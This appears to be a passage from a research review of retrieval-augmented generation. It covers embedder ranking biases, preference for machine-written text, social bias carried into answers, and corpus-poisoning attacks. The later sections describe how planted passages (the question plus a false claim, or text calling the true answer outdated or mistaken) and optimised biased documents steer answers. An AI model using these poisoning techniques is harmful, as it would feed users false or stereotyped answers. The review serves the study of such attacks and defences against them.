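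The 34% drop therefore measures how much a false document harms the answers when the model has nothing to compare it with, not the effect of ranking bias alone. With the original passage, which had neither the right answer nor a wrong one, accuracy was only slightly lower than with no document, partly because the models sometimes replied that the document didn't contain the information. With the correct passage, GPT-4o answered 93.6% of questions correctly and GPT-4o mini 88.0%. So with ranking bias alone, the system mainly loses the benefit of searching, and the false sentence lowers accuracy further.

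The two effects can still work together. Five of the six conventional embedders scored the false passage above the correct one in all 250 pairs, and the sixth did so in 98.8% of them. An attacker who does not know the retriever's weights or the exact question could exploit these preferences by writing a short text that begins with the subject's name and repeats it.

### Do newer embedders have the same preferences?

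The six conventional embedders were Dragon+, Dragon-RoBERTa, COCO-DR, RetroMAE, and Contriever with and without training on the MS MARCO web searches. All six use small encoders from the BERT family, an older type of language model. Fayyaz and colleagues published their pairs and a leaderboard so that others could test newer models. Yet Goyal and colleagues, writing in April 2026, reused five of these embedders and added ColBERTv2. Neither paper covers the commercial embedders from OpenAI or Google, so the figures shouldn't be applied to those products without a new test.

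The results for ReasonIR-8B suggest that size alone doesn't remove the problem. This 2025 embedder has about eight billion parameters, many times more than the BERT-type models, but it still scored the passage without the answer higher in 230 of 250 pairs.

Embedders built from large language models appear to lose much of the original model's ability to tell true statements from false ones. *Fact Or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) compared 12 published embedders with the language models they were built from. On a test of factual accuracy, every embedder scored 12 to 43 percentage points lower than its original model.

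### Does rewriting the question help?

Many RAG systems have a language model reword the question before the search. Goyal and colleagues tested whether this weakens the four preferences. In simple rewriting, the model rephrases the question, so that "When was X published?" becomes "What is the publication date of X?". In HyDE, the model writes an invented passage that answers the question, and the system searches with the embedding of that passage. Query2Doc adds the invented passage to the original question.

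Simple rewriting seemed to work best. It lowered the average size of *t* by 54%, from 8.72 to 4.02, compared with 20% for HyDE and 30% for Query2Doc. It also reduced the number of significant preferences from 21 to 13. But it made almost no difference on the combined test, where the share of correct choices stayed at 0% for RetroMAE and 0.8% for Contriever, and rose from 2.0% to 3.6% for COCO-DR.

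The formula for *t* suggests why. Suppose the short passage scores 0.02 higher on average, and the standard deviation of the differences is also 0.02. With 200 pairs, *t* is 14.1. If rewording doubles the standard deviation, *t* falls to 7.1, although the average advantage is the same.

To check whether this was happening, Goyal and colleagues measured how strongly the scores correlated with each feature. After simple rewriting, the correlation with the answer's position rose by 373% from a low 0.11, and the correlation with repeated words rose by 112% from 0.21. The correlation with length fell by only 10%. They conclude that simple rewriting mostly hides the preferences by adding noise. This is consistent with how little the method changes the questions, whose average length grew from 7.3 words to 8.3.

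HyDE and Query2Doc did more to weaken the preference for short passages, lowering the correlation with length by 56% and 48%. On the combined test, they raised COCO-DR's share of correct choices to 20% and 18%, but the share stayed at 4% or less for Contriever and RetroMAE. Both methods also strengthened the correlation with repeated words, perhaps because the passages they generate repeat words from the question.

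The average *t* is also a poor guide to choosing a method here. HyDE nearly doubled it for COCO-DR, from 4.1 to 7.7, so anyone choosing by average *t* would reject HyDE. Yet HyDE helped most on the combined test, where it improved that retriever's results tenfold.

HyDE can also send the search in the wrong direction. When asked where Cesare Mori was born, the language model wrote about the death of Cesare Borgia. The highest score on the combined test, 26%, came from a version of HyDE with extra training on the document the researchers had used to build the pair. A working system can't be trained this way, because nobody knows in advance which document holds the answer.

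### Source bias

Source bias is a preference for machine-written text over human-written text with the same meaning. Sunhao Dai and colleagues coined the term in 2024. They combined human-written passages and versions reworded by Meta's language model Llama 2, which kept the meaning unchanged, in one corpus. They measured ranking accuracy twice, once counting only the relevant human passages as correct and once counting only the machine versions.

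Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, repeated this experiment. Their measure is the difference between the two accuracies as a percentage of their average:

$$\text{Relative }\Delta=\frac{H-L}{(H+L)/2}\times 100\%$$

The relative difference is (*H* − *L*) divided by the mean of *H* and *L*, where *H* is the nDCG for human passages and *L* the nDCG for machine passages. A negative value means that the retriever favours machine text. On SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, the retriever ANCE ranked a correct human passage first for 15.3% of questions and a correct machine passage first for 24.7%, a relative difference of −47%. All three retrievers that were rerun favoured machine text on both collections in the test.

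The early results made source bias look like a general property of embedding-based retrieval. But all these retrievers had been trained on MS MARCO, so the experiments couldn't separate the effect of the method from that of the training data.

### The low-perplexity explanation

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Trap*, proposed that retrievers favour predictable text. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict:

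$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i)\right)$$

Here *p*(*wᵢ*) is the probability that the model gives to the *i*-th of *N* tokens, given the surrounding text. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Machine-written text usually has a lower perplexity than human-written text, because language models tend to produce likely words.

Wang and colleagues support the proposal with an experiment, a regression and a theorem. In the experiment, Llama 2 rewrote the same documents at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. Lower temperatures produced text with lower perplexity, and ANCE gave that text higher scores. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was stronger than −0.8 in all three collections. But averaging over many documents removes most other variation, so even a very weak effect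 on individual documents can produce a strong correlation.

The regression was meant to separate the effect of perplexity on the retriever's score from the effect of meaning. It first predicted each document's perplexity from its source, human or machine, and then estimated how the score varied with the predicted perplexity. The estimated effect of higher perplexity on the score was negative in 16 of 18 combinations of retriever and collection, and statistically significant in 10 of those 16.

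However, this method is valid only if the source affects the score solely through perplexity. The predicted perplexity has just two values, one for human text and one for machine text, so the estimate is the average score difference between the two sources divided by their average perplexity difference. If machine versions score 0.02 higher and have a perplexity 10 points lower, the estimate is −0.002, whether the higher score came from perplexity, length or word choice. Machine versions in the COVID-19 collection are also shorter, averaging 166 words against 198 for the originals. The regression thus confirms that source bias exists but can't identify perplexity as its cause.

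According to the theorem, language-model training and retrieval training push a passage's vector in related directions, and the retriever therefore learns to favour predictable text. The theorem assumes, among other things, that retrieval training preserves the link between the encoder and the layer that predicts words, but the training might well change it.

Wang and colleagues also tested a correction that subtracts the estimated effect of perplexity from each score. It moved the rankings towards human text, sometimes too far. For ANCE on one collection, Relative Δ went from −21% to +35%. This doesn't prove that perplexity is the cause either, because a penalty on low perplexity would push machine text down even if low perplexity were only a sign that a machine wrote the text.

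### Evidence that training data is the cause

If retrievers inherited the preference from language-model training, it should already be present before they learn from relevance labels. Xion and Nejdl took four retrievers that had not yet learned from such labels and trained each further in three ways: on MS MARCO, on the human passages of the test collection, and on the machine versions of those passages. The table shows Relative Δ for the top-ranked passage. NQ320K is drawn from Natural Questions.

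| Retriever and collection | Before | MS MARCO | Human passages | Machine passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5, SciFact | −117 | −38 | −10 | −17 |
| Contriever, SciFact | +20 | −26 | −17 | −57 |
| AugTriever TQGen+, SciFact | −11 | −76 | +17 | −25 |
| AugTriever All, SciFact | +8 | −71 | −10 | −55 |
| E5, NQ320K | +51 | −17 | +44 | −6 |
| Contriever, NQ320K | +18 | −23 | +96 | −50 |
| AugTriever TQGen+, NQ320K | −96 | +7 | +46 | +16 |
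| AugTriever All, NQ320K | −91 | −5 | +33 | −4 |

Before the further training, half of the values favour human text and half favour machine text, so the preference isn't a fixed property of these models. The last two columns are the most informative because the training differed only in whether humans or machines wrote the passages. In all eight rows, training on machine passages gave a result more favourable to machine text than training on human passages did.

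The evidence on MS MARCO training is less consistent. After it, seven of the eight values favour machine text, but three had moved towards human text. Some of the retrievers had also become very poor at retrieval. AugTriever TQGen+ ranked a correct human passage first for only 9 of the 300 SciFact questions and a correct machine passage first for 20, so its −76% is based on few cases.

In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 13 retrievers and 14 datasets. They scored each retriever by subtracting the machine-written share of its top five results from the human-written share, giving higher ranks more weight. Five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text on all 14 datasets, though not always significantly. The size of the preference varied. TAS-B, for example, scored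 −0.121 on MS MARCO, meaning machine text took 56% of the weighted places instead of half.

They also took three retrievers that had been trained without relevance labels and trained them on MS MARCO. Of the 42 results, 34 moved towards machine text. The other eight had favoured machine text before this training and still did afterwards, but less strongly. Together with the table above, this suggests that training on MS MARCO moves retrievers towards a moderate preference for machine text, whichever kind of text they favoured before.

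Huang and colleagues attribute this preference to the relevance labels in MS MARCO. Passages marked as relevant have lower perplexity and slightly rarer words than the rest of the collection, and machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to recognise the style of relevant passages will therefore also score machine text higher. The retrievers trained on relevance labels still favoured machine text after the researchers had made it longer than the human versions, so length doesn't fully explain the preference.

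To test this explanation, Huang and colleagues changed the negatives used in training. When the negatives were passages marked as relevant to other questions, they had a similar style to the positives, and the average preference for machine text was only 0.023. Adding a hard negative from the wider collection for each question raised the preference to 0.097, and using only hard negatives raised it to 0.109. But the retrievers trained without hard negatives were also less accurate, so developers may have to accept lower accuracy to reduce the bias. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, hard negatives also differ from the other negatives in difficulty and subject, so style may not account for the whole change.

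### Where the explanations conflict

The before-and-after comparisons show that the same pretrained encoder can favour either source, depending on its later training, and that changing only the authorship of the training passages can reverse the preference. These results are strong evidence against Wang and colleagues' claim that source bias is an inherent problem of retrievers built on pretrained language models.

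Perplexity may still be one of the cues that retrievers learn, but the evidence for a large role is weak. Across 57.6 million pairs of questions and documents, Huang and colleagues found correlations between perplexity and score of only −0.02 to −0.03. Even negligible correlations are statistically significant in a sample that large, and these explain at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Xion and Nejdl measured how often the passage with lower perplexity in a matched pair got the higher score. The rate was generally close to the 50% expected by chance, and it was 42% for Contriever on SciFact. They calculated perplexity with the retriever's own encoder and a reattached word-prediction layer, which may fit a retrained encoder badly. Even so, both results concern individual documents, which are what a retriever ranks, so they are stronger evidence than a correlation between averages.

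The training explanation is also incomplete. Huang and colleagues found that relevant passages also have lower perplexity in other human-written datasets, which suggests that training on those datasets should also make retrievers favour machine text. Yet training on the human passages of NQ320K made all four of Xion and Nejdl's retrievers favour human text. The retrievers may have become familiar with the style of that collection, or with passages that reappeared in the test. Xion and Nejdl do not explain why some human-written training data makes retrievers favour human text and some makes them favour machine text.

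The bias also depends on which model wrote the text. When Wang and colleagues replaced Llama 2's versions of SciFact with GPT-4's, the preference for machine text weakened in four of six retrievers and reversed in another. General-purpose embedders, the kind an organisation is most likely to download, differ in the direction of their bias. In tests by Huang and colleagues, GTE favoured machine text on 13 of 14 datasets, BCE favoured human text on 12, and BGE was evenly split.

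## Swapping the embedder: how its bias reaches the answer

Embedders differ in what they favour, but a skew in the retrieved passages matters to users only if it changes the answers. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this skew reaches the answers by changing only the embedder and keeping the corpus and language model fixed.

### The experiment

The test covers gender and politics. The gender task has 145 questions, such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?" Either a man's or a woman's name can be a correct answer. The political task has 200 questions, each with a liberal and a conservative answer to choose from. One asks how a change in the minimum wage affects workers and businesses. A system can lean heavily to one side on either task without saying anything false, so fact-checking would not reveal the bias.

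Kim and colleagues use one bias score throughout:

$$b=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\big(b_1(s)-b_2(s)\big)$$

Here *S* is a set of passages or answers. For each text, *b*₁ is 1 if the text concerns women (or conservative views) and 0 otherwise, and *b*₂ is defined the same way for men (or liberal views). The score runs from −1, when every text concerns men (or liberal views), to 1, when every text concerns women (or conservative views). If 30 of 100 answers name a woman and 70 name a man, the score is −0.40. A passage that mentions both counts as zero.

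The researchers started with GTE-base, a small open embedder with 109 million parameters. They trained it further with the contrastive method, using passages about women or conservative views as positives and passages about men or liberal views as negatives. By varying the length of training and the number of trainable layers, and sometimes mixing the old weights back in, they produced 60 embedders for each of the two tasks. They then chose 20 per task, spread across the range of bias, and connected each to six language models: three sizes of Llama 3.1, two of Gemma 2, and Mistral 7B. Each of the 240 resulting systems retrieved one passage per question.

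### A straight line from embedder to answer

For all six language models, the bias of the answers rose roughly in a straight line with the bias of the embedder. Kim and colleagues write this as

$$R = s\cdot E + L + \varepsilon$$

*R* is the bias of the whole system's answers. *E* is the embedder's bias, measured on the top-ranked passages, so it also depends on which passages the corpus contains. *L* is the bias of the language model when it answers without a passage, and ε is an error term. The sensitivity, *s*, is the share of a change in the embedder's bias that reaches the answers. When *s* is 1, the whole change reaches them, and when *s* is 0, the change has no effect on them.

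The table below gives a worked example for Llama 8B. The first four rows are figures from Kim and colleagues' published tables. The last two are this report's own estimates, calculated from those figures.

| Llama 8B | Gender | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of the original embedder (*E*) | −0.25 | −0.43 |
| Bias of the language model alone (*L*) | −0.52 | −0.85 |
| Bias of the system with the original embedder (*R*) | −0.62 | −0.50 |
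| Embedder bias at which the system's bias is zero | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Estimated sensitivity (*s*) | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Estimated system bias with a neutral embedder | −0.37 | −0.24 |

Two points fix a line, and its slope is the sensitivity:

$$s_{\text{gender}}=\frac{0-(-0.62)}{0.38-(-0.25)}=\frac{0.62}{0.63}\approx 0.98, \qquad s_{\text{politics}}=\frac{0-(-0.50)}{0.40-(-0.43)}=\frac{0.50}{0.83}\approx 0.60$$

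So nearly all of a change in the embedder's gender bias reaches the answers, but only about three-fifths of a change in its political bias does. These values are rough because the zero points come from lines fitted to the retrained embedders, and the original embedder may not lie exactly on them. The same calculation for Llama 405B on gender gives 1.12, which would mean the language model amplified every change.

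The example also shows that ε isn't a small random error. With a neutral embedder, the formula reduces to *L* + ε. For politics that sum is −0.24 and *L* is −0.85, so ε must be about 0.61. Without ε, the formula would put the zero point at an embedder bias of 1.41, which is off the scale. Kim and colleagues attribute ε to factors such as the quality and relevance of the passages. The wording of the prompt may also contribute, since the political prompt told the model to answer from the context only when there was a passage. Whatever the cause, finding the right embedder required testing the assembled system, because the separate scores of the parts weren't enough to identify it.

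### A neutral embedder does not give a neutral system

With an embedder that favours neither men nor women, Llama 8B has an estimated bias of −0.37. If every answer names either a man or a woman, this means that about 69% of the names are men's. For an even split, the embedder has to favour women by 0.38, which offsets the language model's own bias towards men. Kim and colleagues call this reverse-biasing. It worked even for Llama 405B, which is several thousand times the size of the embedder.

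The embedder bias needed for balanced answers depends on the language model. For politics, it was 0.53 with Mistral, 0.04 with Llama 405B and −0.22 with the larger Gemma, whose answers were already balanced without retrieval. An embedder tuned to balance Mistral would therefore push Llama 405B's answers towards conservative views. A company that replaces its language model but keeps its embedder can change the lean of its answers without noticing. In one case, Qwen 2 7B on politics, no embedder could have produced balanced answers, because the model leaned strongly to one side and the retrieved passage had little effect on its answers.

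Retrieval accuracy changed far less than bias did. Kim and colleagues measured nDCG at 1, which depends only on the top-ranked passage, on seven of the BEIR datasets. The original embedder scored 0.526. The embedders that balanced the gender task scored between 0.519 and 0.528, and those that balanced the political task scored between 0.481 and 0.526. For Llama 8B, the embedder's gender bias moved by 0.63, almost a third of the scale, while accuracy fell by 0.007. The political change lowered accuracy more, by 0.045, or about 9% of the original score.

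Two embedders that rank close together on an accuracy leaderboard can therefore lead to quite different answers. The leaderboard's datasets mostly cover scientific papers, financial questions and duplicate questions, where it rarely matters whether a passage concerns a man or a woman. Bias has to be measured separately, and the results can then guide the choice of embedder. Dutta (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Embedding Models*, compared embedders for police document search and concluded that organisations can reduce racial bias cheaply by choosing the right one.

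Retraining changed the bias and kept the accuracy, which neither of two cruder corrections did. Picking at random among the top three or top eight passages left the bias where it was, since most of those passages had the same bias. Strengthening the part of each question's vector that points towards the word "female" changed the bias but lowered nDCG at 1 to 0.42 or less.

### How far the result reaches

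The experiment has only two groups per task, and the prompts ask for a single name or letter. A system allowed to write a longer answer could name several people or give both political positions. Each system also received only one passage, so no other passage could contradict it.

A language model, GPT-4o-mini, classified passages by the group they concerned. On a sample of political texts, its labels matched those of human annotators 60% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another only 64% of the time. Random errors would largely average out over 200 questions, but a consistent bias in the labels would shift the measured bias of every embedder, and the zero points with it.

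The linear relationship also held for a second embedder, E5-base-v2, and for other corpora, which suggests that the general pattern is fairly robust. But the six language models date from 2024, and their sensitivities varied so much that there is little reason to expect the same values in newer models.

### Reranking several passages

Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended the model to systems that retrieve two, three or five passages:

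$$R=\sum_{p=1}^{k} w_p E_p + L + \varepsilon$$

Each position *p* in the list now has its own bias, *E*ₚ, and its own weight, *w*ₚ. To estimate the weights, the researchers made a separate candidate list for each of the two groups and filled each position from one list or the other with a set probability. They repeated this for many combinations and fitted the formula to the results. Early positions had the most influence with Llama, while later positions had more weight with Qwen on gender. The formula predicted political bias well for all four language models. However, it explained only 40% of the variation for Gemma on gender with five passages, possibly in part because Gemma refused about half of those questions.

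Their baseline figures show that retrieval can introduce a bias that the language model barely had. On questions asking for a notable person in some occupation, Llama 8B had a gender bias of −0.07 without retrieval. With one retrieved biography, its bias was −0.80, the same as the retriever's. On politics, where the corpus was balanced, retrieval reduced Llama's bias from −0.72 to −0.30. *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (2026) also reports that retrieved text sometimes made a model's answers less biased. Whether retrieval reduces bias depends on how the bias of the passages compares with the model's.

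A score of zero can also mean that the system didn't answer. Mistral refused all the gender questions when it had no passage, which gave it a perfect score of zero. With one biography in the prompt, it refused fewer than 1% of them and had a bias of −0.78.

The correction that Zhao and colleagues propose, FARO, leaves the embedder alone and changes the order of its candidates. It gives each passage an adjusted score for each position:

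$$\mathrm{Rel}_i-\frac{\mu}{|Q|}\,w_p\,a_i$$

Rel is the passage's similarity to the question, *a* is 1 or −1 depending on its group, |*Q*| is the number of questions, and μ sets the strength of the correction. The program tries 81 values of μ, predicts the bias each would produce with the fitted formula, and keeps the most relevant ranking with a predicted bias between −0.1 and 0.1. With the new rankings, the systems' actual bias fell within that range in 17 of 24 settings.

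How much relevance was lost depended on the corpus. Balancing Llama's political answers lowered relevance by less than 2%, on a scale from the worst to the best choice among 20 candidates. On the gender task with two passages, bias went from −0.80 to 0.02, but relevance fell by 11% because the corpus had fewer biographies of women to choose from. Relevance here is the embedder's own similarity score, so these figures don't measure whether the answers got worse. The method also needs a group label for every passage, which few corpora have.

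A small average gender bias can hide larger biases on individual topics. Park, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave a system questions with two correct candidates, a man and a woman, and counted how often it named only the man or only the woman. It favoured men on questions about actors and filmmakers, and women on questions about human rights. Across five such topics, the differences averaged 0.04 percentage points because they nearly cancelled out, but their average size regardless of direction was 1.75 points.

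Retraining the retriever as Kim and colleagues had done barely reduced the average size of the difference across all nine topics, from 1.69 to 1.62 points, because it pushed every topic in the same direction. This was a hard test for that method, since a reranker then chose five of the retriever's 30 passages and could undo part of the change. Park and colleagues reduced the average to 0.83 points by training a separate reranker for each topic. They had the language model answer from each passage alone, and trained the reranker to prefer passages that led the model to name the candidate from the neglected group. Using one reranker for all topics brought no improvement. The remaining differences are small, averaging less than one reply in a hundred, and the method works only if the operator can assign each question to a topic.

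### Planted documents that amplify social bias

If bias in the retrieved passages biases the answers, an attacker can introduce that bias deliberately. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias Amplification in RAG*, using questions where the correct response is that the context doesn't settle the answer. In one, a boy and a girl stay behind after a mathematics class to talk to the teacher, and the question is who does well in mathematics.

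A language model wrote the planted documents. The researchers scored each draft on how credible it seemed, how much authority it claimed (citing invented studies raised this score), and how reliably it led the target model to the stereotyped answer. High-scoring drafts then guided the next round of writing.

The share of stereotyped answers rose in all 24 comparisons across four language models. It rose from 33% to 80% on positively worded gender questions with GPT-4o-mini, and from 20% to 90% on a test of age stereotypes with Llama 3 8B.

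Besides planting text, the attacker moved the documents' stored vectors towards the target questions, put the documents first in the index so that they would win ties, changed the prompt so that the model would treat them as fact, and fed biased answers back into the corpus. Someone who can only publish a web page can't take these extra steps. An earlier attack that used only planted passages is a better guide to what an outsider could achieve. In a comparison on the same gender questions, it raised the share from 33% to 57%.

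The tests were also small. Most of the reported rates on the gender and disability questions are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 questions per test. If so, the rise from 33% to 80% is a change from 5 to 12 stereotyped answers. The effect is likely real because the results consistently point in the same direction, but its size is uncertain. As a defence, Wang and colleagues added random noise to the question's vector and told the model to be fair. GPT-4o-mini's rate was then 50% on positive questions and zero on negative ones. The reported improvements imply starting rates of about 57% and 50%, which match the attack with planted passages alone, not the 80% of the full attack.

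In *Your RAG is Unfair*, Bagwe and Chaturvedi (2025) use a backdoor for a similar purpose. Neither attack requires false information. The results on the gender task imply that adding many accurate, well-written profiles of male athletes could change which athletes a system names.

### What would a fair result be?

All these experiments treat a score of zero as the goal. Zhao and colleagues say this follows from how they designed their questions and is not a general requirement. How biased their retriever looks depends heavily on the goal. Their corpus has a bias of −0.49, which means that about 75% of its biographies are of men. The retriever's bias of −0.80 means that about 90% of its top-ranked biographies are. If the goal is equal shares, that is 40 percentage points too many men. If the goal is to match the corpus, it is 15 too many, or a different number if the occupations in the questions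 have a different gender mix from the corpus as a whole. If only relevance matters, we can't tell whether there are too many men without checking whether those biographies were the best answers.

The case for equal shares is strongest when many answers are equally good. Thousands of people could be named as a famous athlete, so a system that names a man four times out of five gives millions of users a skewed picture that the facts don't require. Equal shares are also easy to check. But the standard works badly when the evidence favours one side. If 95 of 100 trials find that a drug works, a list with five trials on each side would mislead the reader. Someone also has to decide which groups count, and most of this research recognises only two.

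Matching the corpus avoids false balance of that kind. A retriever that reproduces the mix of a well-chosen collection adds no slant, and a library or an archive may want that. But the mix may only reflect who had the time and money to write, and anyone who can add documents can change what counts as fair under this standard. An outside standard is harder to manipulate. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) compared how often parties and politicians appeared in results against past elections, polls and media coverage. Search engines mentioned the far right more than these would predict, particularly in Europe. However, outside standards can disagree, and most subjects have no election results to compare against.

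The system's ranking by similarity differs from ranking by relevance alone because similarity also reflects the embedder's preferences for certain lengths or styles. When twenty biographies answer a question equally well, those preferences can decide which comes first. The argument for ranking by relevance alone is that users want the best answer to their question, and any other goal sometimes means passing over a better passage, as the 11% loss in the gender task illustrates.

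Relevance can also depend on who is asking. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of questions about the same news story, one from a left-leaning and one from a right-leaning point of view, and searched a balanced set of about 17,000 articles. Five embedders and BM25 all returned more articles that matched the lean of the question. The effect was small. For OpenAI's embedder, it amounts to swapping one left-leaning article in the top ten for a right-leaning one in roughly every four or five pairs. This could be seen as serving users well, since the articles match what they asked about, or as confirming what they already believe. Tang and colleagues take the second view of political news but accept that tailoring results to a user isn't harmful in itself.

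Equal shares seem the most defensible standard where the answers are equally good, and relevance seems the most defensible where one answer is better supported. The operator has to decide which kind of question the system mostly gets, and whom it should be fair to. In *Who Benefits from RAG?*, Dehghan and McDonald (2026) measure separately how often a group's documents reach the language model, how useful they are, and how much the model draws on them. A system could give two groups of authors equal places in the top-k and still write its answers from only one of them. Park and colleagues found a similar gap between retrieval and answers. On eight of nine topics, the woman's article reached the top five more often than the man's, yet on four topics the answers favoured the man. *Fair RAG* (2026) therefore corrects both the ranking and the output, and lets the operator set the target mix of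 groups.

Neither equal shares nor relevance could justify giving people worse search results because of the variety of English they use. Tang and colleagues also took medical questions that patients had put to doctors online and rewrote them with features of African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak, while keeping the content the same. All six retrievers ranked the doctor's answer lower on average for the rewritten versions. The rewriting introduced some errors, which probably exaggerates the gap, but real questions in the two varieties showed a gap in the same direction.

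## Experiments that add documents to the corpus

In a typical corpus-poisoning experiment, researchers choose some questions and a false answer to each, add a few texts to a public question-answering corpus, and count the responses that contain the false answer. Because the researchers add the texts themselves, these experiments don't measure how hard it would be for an attacker to get texts into a corpus.

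### Planted passages that changed no answers

In 2023, Zhong, Huang, Wettig and Chen published an early attack of this kind in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. They showed that an attacker who knew a dense retriever's weights could plant a small set of passages that the retriever would return for many questions, including ones the attacker had never seen. The passages were meaningless strings, tuned until their embeddings were close to those of many questions.

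An outsider who fills the retrieved results with meaningless strings can still have almost no control over the answer, because the strings contain no claim for a language model to repeat. When Zou and colleagues reran the attack as a baseline for PoisonedRAG, the strings took 99% of the top-five places on Natural Questions, but only 1% of the responses contained the attacker's answer.

### PoisonedRAG

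Zou and colleagues designed a narrower attack that gives the attacker control over the answer. The attacker selects particular questions in advance and adds five texts to the corpus for each. The attacker can't read the corpus or query the language model, and in the black-box version also knows nothing about the retriever. Each text consists of the question and a short machine-written passage that supports the attacker's false answer.

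The main tests used three question sets, each with its own corpus: Natural Questions (2,681,468 Wikipedia passages), HotpotQA (5,233,329 Wikipedia passages), and MS MARCO (8,841,823 web passages). HotpotQA's questions require facts from more than one document. For each question, Contriever retrieved five passages and one of eight language models answered: Google's PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 2, or three sizes of Vicuna, an open model derived from Llama.

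With PaLM 2 on Natural Questions, the black-box attack succeeded for 97% of the questions. Across all eight models, success ranged from 88% to 97% on Natural Questions, from 93% to 99% on HotpotQA, and from 89% to 96% on MS MARCO. Knowing the retriever's weights made little difference, because a text containing the question's own wording already gets retrieved. With PaLM 2, the white-box version also reached 97% on Natural Questions, and on MS MARCO it reached 90%, compared with 91% for the black-box version.

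The baselines help distinguish whether planted texts are retrieved from whether they change the answer. Each cell below gives the share of the top five retrieved texts that were planted, followed by the attack success rate with PaLM 2.

| Planted texts, five per question | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100%, 3% | 100%, 6% | 100%, 2% |
| Meaningless strings (Zhong and colleagues) | 99%, 1% | 100%, 1% | 97%, 3% |
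| The false claim alone | 48%, 69% | 99%, 100% | 36%, 57% |
| The question and the false claim | 96%, 97% | 100%, 99% | 89%, 91% |

On HotpotQA, the retriever returned the false claim even when the attacker left out the question. This may be because HotpotQA's questions name specific people and works, so any short text about them ranks high. On the other two datasets, the attacker lost at least half of the places in the retrieved results by leaving out the question.

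As the last row also shows, planted texts took 96% of the places on Natural Questions in the main test, so the model usually received five texts that agreed with one another and no genuine passage. Zou and colleagues therefore ran a separate test that fixed the number of planted texts among the five. On Natural Questions, one planted text alongside four genuine passages produced the false answer for 48% of questions. Two planted texts did so for 76%, three for 84%, four for 90% and five for 100%. Results on the other two sets were similar, so the 97% depends on crowding out the genuine passages.

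The attack also worked in larger and more elaborate systems. With 21 million Wikipedia passages in the corpus, success on the Natural Questions set was 95%. Self-RAG and CRAG, two designs that check whether retrieved text is relevant, lowered it to 77% and 78%. The reduction was small because the planted texts, though false, are relevant. An agent that could search repeatedly gave the false answer for 72% of Natural Questions, 58% of HotpotQA and 52% of MS MARCO questions. The attack still succeeded 99% of the time when the retriever used cosine similarity instead of the dot product, although cosine is in theory less favourable to texts of this type.

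Users who asked other questions would have noticed almost nothing. Zou and colleagues tested 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted. The black-box texts appeared in the retrieved results for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers.

### Which questions the researchers asked

PoisonedRAG used 100 questions per dataset, split into ten trials of ten randomly drawn questions. All of them had short factual answers, such as a date or a name. GPT-4 generated a false answer to each question, and the researchers checked by hand that it differed from the true one. Most later studies copied this design, including the sample of 100. With a sample that size, chance alone can move a measured rate of 50% by about ten percentage points in either direction.

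Before the attack, the system answered 70% of the Natural Questions sample correctly, 80% of HotpotQA and 83% of MS MARCO. Because it already failed to answer about 30 of the 100 Natural Questions correctly, the attack's 97% success rate includes at most about 70 cases in which a false answer replaced a correct one.

Selecting questions at random keeps researchers from picking easy targets, but an attacker would choose valuable questions, such as which product to buy or whether a company is solvent. Many such questions are open-ended, and Zou and colleagues excluded those because success is hard to count without a single right answer. The test questions also used the exact wording that the attacker had prepared for. This match may matter less than expected, because in the medical tests by Xian and colleagues the planted texts usually ranked high even after GPT-4 had rephrased the questions.

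These question sets also don't represent a corpus in which dozens of documents repeat the true answer, as a company's files might for its holiday policy. A planted text in such a corpus would face more competition, both for a place in the top-k and for influence over the model's answer.

### One planted document instead of five

Adding five texts about the same question to a corpus takes more access than adding one, and is easier to notice. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question. They first reran PoisonedRAG under this limit. Contriever still retrieved the planted text for 99% of the Natural Questions sample, but the attack's success rate fell to between 52% and 69% with four GPT models, including GPT-4o. Nearly all of the loss came after retrieval, when the model generated an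 answer from the planted text and genuine passages together.

Zhang and colleagues checked 50 questions without any attack and found that most had fewer than three relevant passages in the top five results. A single planted text may therefore have appeared alongside only one or two passages with the right answer.

Unlike PoisonedRAG, the paper's own attack, CorruptRAG, plants text that mentions the correct answer and describes it as outdated. If the model also receives genuine passages, this gives it an explanation for why they disagree with the planted text. The attacker has to know the correct answer, which is seldom an obstacle. Contriever returned the planted text for 98% of questions, slightly less often than it returned PoisonedRAG's, yet the success rate rose to between 85% and 97% across the four models and two versions of the attack. It stayed about the same when the system retrieved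 30 passages instead of five.

In DenialRAG, by Zhurekbay and colleagues, the planted passage calls the correct answer a mistake and gives a reason why earlier sources got it wrong. When the researchers removed this denial, average attack success across four models fell by 20.5 percentage points on Natural Questions (from 79.0% to 58.5%), by 12.6 points on HotpotQA and by 18.2 points on MS MARCO. No other change to the passage lowered success as much. A bare false claim leaves the model to resolve the conflict with the other passages and with what it learned in training, whereas a denial can lead it to resolve that conflict in the attacker's favour.

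Two small models gave the false answer for 83% to 93% of questions, whether the DenialRAG passage appeared alone or with up to 19 genuine passages, and its position in the list made no consistent difference. The researchers always put the passage into the model's context for this test, so the results cover only what happens after retrieval. In a working system, the planted passage would first have to outrank the others.

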